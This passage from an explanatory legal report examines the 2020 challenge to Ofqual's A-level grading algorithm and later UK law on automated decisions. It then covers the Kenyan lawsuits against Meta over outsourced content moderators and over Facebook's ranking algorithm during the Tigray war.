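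The complaint about consultation was that the final model differed from the one Ofqual had announced. Ofqual consulted the public in April, and in May it said it would put "more weight" on a school's history than on teachers' grades. This gave fair warning of the general approach, but did not make clear that teachers' grades would have no weight at all in large classes.

The data protection arguments were more novel. The law required Ofqual to use personal data fairly and keep it accurate. Parfitt-Ford's lawyers said it had done neither, because it had profiled students by using automated processing to predict their performance, mainly from other people's results. Ofqual could point to a test on 2019 data, in which the model predicted grades to within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But that test assumed the schools' rankings were correct, and a student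 can lose a university place by one grade. Ofqual could also have argued that a calculated grade was openly an estimate, and that an estimate can be an accurate record even if the prediction is wrong.

Another argument concerned solely automated decisions, which are decisions about a person made without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricted such decisions where they had legal or similarly significant effects. Mishcon de Reya's *Potential data protection challenges to A level results* quotes a 14 August statement from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Ofqual had told the regulator that no automated decision-making took place, and had pointed to the involvement of teachers and exam boards.

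Teachers influenced the outcome, since their ranking determined which students got the school's better grades. But they ranked students before the calculation and had no say in its result, and no examiner had any work to read afterwards. The Home Office had a stronger case for human involvement, because its officials decided every visa application. Even if a court had found that the grades were solely automated decisions, the model might have remained lawful, because Article 22 allowed such decisions when other legislation authorised them. In those cases, the Data Protection Act 2018 gave people a right to ask for reconsideration or for a new decision that was not solely automated, which would have been valuable to a student with the wrong grade.

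Finally, the lawyers alleged unlawful discrimination. They could also have used the public sector equality duty, on which Ed Bridges had won his facial recognition case three days before their letter. Ofqual was better prepared than the police had been. It had published an equality assessment in April, and its technical report found no evidence that the grading process had introduced bias against any demographic or socio-economic group. But that finding is about averages, and a model can be right on average for every group and still misjudge the best student in a weak school.

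No court ruled on any of these arguments.

### Why the government gave way

Scotland's government had abandoned a similar system on 11 August, the day before Parfitt-Ford's first letter, so ministers in London already had a precedent that his challenge had not influenced. FE Week's *Legal action threat over A-level results fiasco* reported that his petition had more than 135,000 signatures by 14 August. It eventually passed 250,000. Students protested in Westminster, and the equality regulator warned that it might intervene.

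The Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings public-interest lawsuits, was preparing a separate claim for six students who had lost at least two grades against their teachers' assessments. One of them, Michael, had received three Es instead of three Bs, according to Landmark Chambers' *A level results system*. The six were better placed than Parfitt-Ford to show a judge how the model could affect an individual. The group wanted a right to appeal on academic merit and a rule that no grade could fall by more than one, Schools Week's *From all Bs to Es* reported. Greater Manchester Combined Authority threatened a third claim. Its *GMCA letter to Ofqual, 17 August 2020* argued that the model indirectly discriminated against ethnic minorities, who were more likely to attend large colleges. The authority published the letter just over an hour after the government had given way.

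On Saturday 15 August, Williamson was still promising "No U-turn, no change". That afternoon Ofqual published guidance that let students appeal on the basis of mock exam results, but withdrew it within hours, after Williamson objected. Ofqual's board met at 10pm. Its chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that the board had seen the situation was "rapidly getting out of control" and had worried about policies that would not fit Ofqual's legal duties, FE Week reported. This is the best evidence that the law influenced the decision, although the worry seems to have been about the changing appeals policy, not Parfitt-Ford's letter.

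The reversal came at four o'clock on Monday 17 August. His lawyers were less than 24 hours from filing, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* (2020). Williamson said he had realised over the weekend that there were "unfairnesses" in the system. In her note, MacNamara blamed a collapse in public confidence, which she traced to the treatment of outstanding students, the advantage to independent schools and some bizarre individual results.

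The threat of a lawsuit probably made delay less attractive, since Ofqual would soon have had to defend the model before a judge, but it is unlikely to have been decisive. The government conceded more than either Parfitt-Ford's first letter or the Good Law Project had asked for, which suggests that it was trying to end a political crisis and not just settle a claim. Foxglove credits its legal threats together with "mass petitions and national disgust", which is a more modest and more convincing explanation than its claim to have "forced" the reversal.

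### What teachers' grades did to results

Students received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's, according to Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual’s exam algorithm* (2020). At least 37.7% of final A-level grades must therefore have been A or above. Teachers also decided the grades in 2021, after the government cancelled exams again, and 44.3% were A or above, Schools Week reported.

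For students whom the model had marked down, this was plainly better. But it removed the only check on differences between schools. Students whose teachers had tried to predict realistically now competed with students whose teachers had assumed everyone would have a good day. Officials had also worried in March that teachers' predictions might be unfair to disadvantaged students and some ethnic minorities. In evidence published by the House of Commons, Ofqual maintained that standardisation "did improve the level of fairness", but acknowledged that people had not found the result acceptable. Ofqual may well have been right about fairness between schools, but the students were complaining about fairness to individuals. Without exams, they had almost no way to prove they were exceptions.

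### Would the claim be stronger today?

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since rewritten the rules on solely automated decisions. Section 80, which replaces Article 22, came into force on 5 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026). The old rules still apply to decisions taken before that date. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also had a statutory duty to deal with complaints about their use of personal data.

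The old law forbade solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. Organisations may now generally take them if they provide safeguards, as Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) explains. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Ofqual's formula used exam results and rankings, so those limits would probably not apply to it.

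A student who wanted to stop such a model would therefore have a weaker argument about automated decisions than Parfitt-Ford had, although that argument was not certain to succeed, because Ofqual might have qualified for the old exception for decisions authorised by law. A student who wanted to correct a single grade would be in a stronger position. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. That would make it harder for Ofqual to argue that the teachers' rankings counted as meaningful human involvement. If the decision were found to be solely automated, an appeals process that refused to consider whether the grade was right would be hard to reconcile with the student's right to contest it.

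Section 80 changes little in the rest of the claim, so Ofqual would still have to answer the arguments about its statutory purpose, discrimination, and the fairness and accuracy of its data.

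## The Kenyan cases against Meta and responsibility for outsourced work

Meta has fought the Kenyan cases for more than four years, whereas the British government quickly gave up both of its algorithms. Former content moderators, workers who review posts and remove those that break a platform's rules, brought two of the cases over their treatment at an outsourcing company in Nairobi. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group brought another over the algorithm that decides what Facebook users see. Foxglove has supported all three alongside the Kenyan lawyer Mercy Mutemi. The Ford Foundation now funds Foxglove's work for technology workers. None of the cases appeared to have reached trial by early December 2026.

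### From Meta to the moderators

Meta uses software and people to check posts. The software can recognise copies of banned images and estimate whether a new post breaks the rules, but it makes more mistakes with irony, local slang and languages for which it has little training data. People review many of the doubtful cases and users' complaints, and their decisions can also improve the software. In *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, Odongo describes the Nairobi moderators as having helped to train the platforms' algorithms.

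Meta obtained most of its African moderation from Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). A judge summarised Sama's sworn statement about the arrangement in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others*, a decision published by Kenya Law (2023). Sama said that Meta hired Sama's parent company, which subcontracted the work to its Kenyan subsidiary, and the subsidiary hired the moderators. Sama concluded that the subsidiary had no direct legal relationship with Meta, but its statement also described two contracts between them, one for moderation and one for labelling data. The companies did not show the judge the moderation contract.

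The moderators worked in SRT, a review system that Meta owned. It sent them posts, which they left up or removed under Facebook's rules. Mahlet Yilma Lemma, an Ethiopian moderator, said she had to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video, finish each post within a minute, and handle 500 to 1,000 posts a day. Sama replied that this was impossible because it implied a 16-hour day. At a minute each, 1,000 posts would take nearly 17 hours, but 500 would roughly fill an eight-hour shift.

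### What the moderators claim

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had worked for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, he said he had earned about $2.20 an hour for reviewing posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the job adverts had not warned him. That alleged deception is part of his human trafficking claim. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, he also alleges irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting.

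In January 2023 Sama told its moderators, about 260 people by their own count, that it was leaving content moderation and would make them redundant. In March a group of them sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the outsourcing company that was to replace Sama. Reports put the number of claimants at between 183 and 187. The best figure is probably 183, which matches the title of the trial court's December 2023 ruling, issued after later claimants had joined. The 187 figure may come from the title of an appeal, which counts all the respondents, including Majorel and two Meta companies.

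The claimants call the redundancy a sham and say the companies were retaliating for Motaung's lawsuit. Reuters' *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor* (2024) reports that they also allege retaliation for trying to organise a union. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta* reports that more than 150 moderators who worked on Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI products formed a union in May 2023. That was four months after the redundancy notices, so the claim must refer to earlier organising.

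Sama's explanations were inconsistent. It told the moderators that it had decided to concentrate on labelling images for AI, but according to them it told the Nairobi labour office that it had lost its contracts. It also told the moderators that it was moving their last day from 28 February to 31 March to give them more time, but later told the court that Meta had asked for the extension to give the new contractor time to prepare. This is good evidence that Sama did not tell its staff everything, but weaker evidence of retaliation, since a company that has lost its client might prefer to describe the loss as a change of strategy.

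The moderators also allege that Meta blacklisted them by telling Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama, and that Majorel rejected applicants for that reason. Majorel replied that it chose its own staff and that the email Lemma had produced only acknowledged her application. To prove that Meta gave this instruction, the moderators would probably need its messages to Majorel or an admission from a witness.

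Fasica Gebrekidan, who reviewed Amharic posts about the war in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia, described the psychological harm. She screamed the first time she watched a killing on live video, she said, and had suffered from migraines and insomnia ever since. Her gross pay was 60,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $414, and a third of that was an allowance for working abroad. Sama and the moderators gave the court very different accounts of the conditions:

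| Subject | The moderators | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about the work | Lemma had applied to be a call-centre agent, and nobody explained the risks | The offer letter named the job, training included sample posts, and recruits could refuse |
| Speed | Meta's targets affected their pay | Speed was not a ground for dismissal |
| Disturbing images | Blurring them slowed the work and caused mistakes, which counted against the moderator | Moderators could blur images, mute videos or watch in black and white |
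| Counselling | Counsellors were not psychologists or psychiatrists, and group sessions were not confidential | Accredited counsellors were available at all hours, with sessions every two weeks |
| Medical insurance | Outpatient cover was too small for psychiatric treatment | Cover was 1 million shillings for inpatients and 50,000 for outpatients |

The moderators had little medical evidence at first. Sama's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that they had produced a single medical report, which described a case of insomnia. They have since added much more, including a Nairobi psychiatrist's diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 moderators. Their lawyers filed these diagnoses in December 2024.

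Meta's main defence is that it is not responsible: it says it did not recruit, employ or dismiss the moderators, and that it may buy services from any company it chooses.

### Can Meta be sued in Kenya?

Jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a case against a party, whether or not that party has done anything wrong. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over its American and Irish companies, which were not registered in Kenya and, it said, did no business there. According to a ruling in Kenya Law (2023), Motaung answered that Meta earned advertising revenue in Kenya. Mutemi added that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users and that Meta paid the country's digital service tax.

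JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) reports that on 6 February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri of the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case because doing so would be premature. Gakeri's decision seems to have been narrower than Nothias's account, which credits the argument about Meta's Kenyan business. He found that Motaung should have obtained permission to serve court papers abroad, and gave him a chance to do so instead of ending the case over a procedural mistake. Motaung got that permission almost a year later. On 20 April 2023 Justice Nduma Nderi rejected similar objections from Meta in the mass-dismissal case.

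Meta appealed against both rulings and lost on 20 September 2024, as reported in Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). The Court of Appeal held that only a full hearing could settle the disputed facts, including where the alleged violations took place and whether Meta had employed the moderators. It did not find that Meta does business in Kenya. The cases against Meta can go to trial, where it may be able to raise many of the same points with evidence.

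### Is Meta the employer?

The moderators' greatest success was a ruling on 2 June 2023, in which Justice Byram Ongaya called Meta their "primary or principal" employer. Later accounts often shorten this to "true employer". But Ongaya was deciding only whether to grant interim orders, which last until a case is decided.

Ongaya relied on an English case, *Cable & Wireless v Muscat* (2006). Under its test, an employer must provide paid work, the worker must perform it, and the employer must have control, but the wages can come through someone else. He found that Meta supplied the work and the software, set the standards, supervised the moderators digitally and worked out their pay. Sama recruited and trained them, provided an office and managed personnel, so he treated it as Meta's agent.

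There are serious objections to this. The moderators had agreed their terms with Sama, which accepted that it was their employer, and any company that outsources a call centre also sets standards and monitors results. If that made the client an employer, most companies that outsource work would be employers of their contractors' staff. Ongaya himself quoted a Kenyan ruling that control is no longer conclusive and that documents and methods of payment are critical.

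The moderators' best reply is that Meta's control was unusually detailed. They say SRT recorded how long they worked and how long they spent in the bathroom. If so, Meta was managing individual workers, not just checking the quality of a service. Sama says its own managers tracked the work.

Ongaya decided all this without written evidence from Meta or Majorel. He rejected Meta's affidavit because it was dated a month in the future and lacked proof that an Irish notary had properly witnessed it. He rejected Majorel's because the lawyer who witnessed it had no current practising certificate. He also relied heavily on the companies' failure to disclose the outsourcing contract. That was reasonable at the time, but the court could reach different conclusions if Meta produces the contract at trial.

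His orders stopped the redundancies, extended the moderators' contracts, required proper psychiatric care and protected foreign workers from deportation. They also barred Meta from using Majorel for the same work unless Sama's moderators kept their jobs. Majorel's lawyer later said that the orders had forced the company to dismiss more than 200 of its own staff in December 2023.

Ongaya encouraged the parties to settle, and in August 2023 they agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice. The talks collapsed that October, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Mutemi accused the companies of "buying time". The moderators' supporters also accused Meta and Sama of ignoring the interim orders, and a speaker repeats this complaint in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa*. In December 2023 the court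 refused to hold Meta in contempt.

The Court of Appeal cancelled Ongaya's whole ruling in September 2024, on the same day that it rejected Meta's jurisdiction appeals. In Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), the judges explained that he had in effect written a final judgment before hearing the evidence. They left the question of whether Meta was the employer for trial. The moderators therefore lost both the finding that Meta employed them and the temporary protection that came with it. NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* mentions both decisions, but Nothias (2026) still reports the employer finding without mentioning that it was cancelled.

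### Did Meta or Sama break the law?

No court has yet answered this, and the answer does not depend entirely on who the employer was, since Meta could be the employer and have treated the moderators lawfully, or be liable without being the employer. Mutemi cites a 2005 Court of Appeal decision, *C.P.C. Industrial Products v Kosgei*, for the principle that a business which assigns and supervises outsourced work cannot escape liability when that work harms someone. Health and safety law also imposes duties on whoever occupies a workplace, and Ongaya thought a digital workplace could count. This may be more promising for the moderators, because they would have to prove control over the work but not an employment contract.

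The case has moved slowly since the appeal. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reports that Nderi postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026. In April the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to face cross-examination about her affidavit, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*. It also ordered the cross-examination of people who had made statements for Sama and for the occupational safety authorities, and refused to dismiss an amended version of Motaung's claim.

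allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) announced a few days later that the court had ruled in favour of 187 moderators. This almost certainly refers to the April order, which was a procedural win and not a finding that anyone had broken the law. It could still be important. O'Hanlon had stated that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its system had no surveillance features, which are two of the main facts in dispute. The parties were then waiting for a hearing date, and there has been no public sign of one since.

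Another 30 former moderators sued in August 2026 for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One of them accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who would not comply. It is unclear whether Foxglove supports this suit. The claim amounts to 120 million shillings per person, while Majorel's lawyer said the 2023 claimants were seeking 1 million each.

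### Who should be liable for outsourced work?

While the courts have been considering this, politicians have tried to change the law. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which was before Kenya's Senate in 2024, would have made outsourcing firms, not the companies that hire them, responsible for their workers' employment claims. That December, President William Ruto told a public meeting that the law had already changed and that nobody would take such firms to court again, although Parliament had not passed the bill.

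The case for such a law is that foreign companies will send more work to Kenya if they know they will not be responsible for a contractor's disputes. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has effectively taken Meta's side. But the contractor may lack both the money to compensate workers and the power to protect them. Sama could hire more counsellors, but it could not redesign SRT or control what Facebook's users posted.

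The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, is campaigning for a change in the opposite direction. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Ongaya had suggested a position in between. He accepted that Meta could outsource the work, but wanted it to show how its contract divided an employer's duties, and held it responsible for them if it did not. Such a law would leave outsourcing legal but make it harder for each company to shift responsibility to the other. Any new law would probably matter more to future moderators than to Motaung and the others, because legislation does not normally apply to past events.

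### The Ethiopian case and Facebook's ranking algorithm

Meta cannot attribute Facebook's ranking algorithm to a contractor. On 14 December 2022, Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, filed a petition in Kenya's High Court alleging that the algorithm spread hatred during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022.

Meareg's father, Meareg Amare, was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the Ethiopian government. Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead. Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, says false accusations on Facebook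 have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia.

In the alleged loop, Facebook promotes posts that it expects people to comment on, share or react to. An accusation against a neighbour provokes many reactions, so Facebook shows it to more people, some of whom react in turn. This can happen without anyone at Meta wanting the post to spread. Gathimba adds that the company often preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts, because removals could hurt its engagement metrics. Meta says that it invests heavily in moderation and works with local partners, but Ethiopian partners complained that it was complacent about their reports.

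Even if the court accepts that description, the petitioners have to connect it to what happened to them. Other users wrote the posts, and an accusation can spread through shares and private messages without a ranking algorithm. The comments are strong evidence that people on Facebook wanted to harm Meareg Amare, but they do not show that the algorithm brought the posts to his killers or to anyone who helped them. Meta's records of who saw the posts, and why, could help settle this. The petitioners also want changes for the future, and they may need to prove less about a single death to get them.

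According to Tech Policy Press' *How Lawsuits in Kenya Seek to Hold Meta Accountable*, they are asking for a restitution fund, an algorithm that no longer promotes hatred, and enough moderators with the right languages. Nothias puts the fund at 1.6 billion. Musambi (2024) instead attaches a $1.6 billion demand to the moderators' case in the Associated Press report *Kenya*. This is probably a mistake, because the Court of Appeal's summary of the moderators' petition mentions no such sum, and 1 million shillings for each of 183 people would be only about $1.3 million.

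Meta argued that this case, too, should not be heard in Kenya, partly because Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it had jurisdiction because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. The filing date mattered because Sama stopped the work about three months later. The court also found the issues substantial enough for a larger panel of judges.

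The parties were due back in court on 12 November 2026, when Meta was to oppose the petitioners' request to add new evidence. No decision on that request has been publicly reported, and the court has not yet considered whether the algorithm contributed to Meareg Amare's death.
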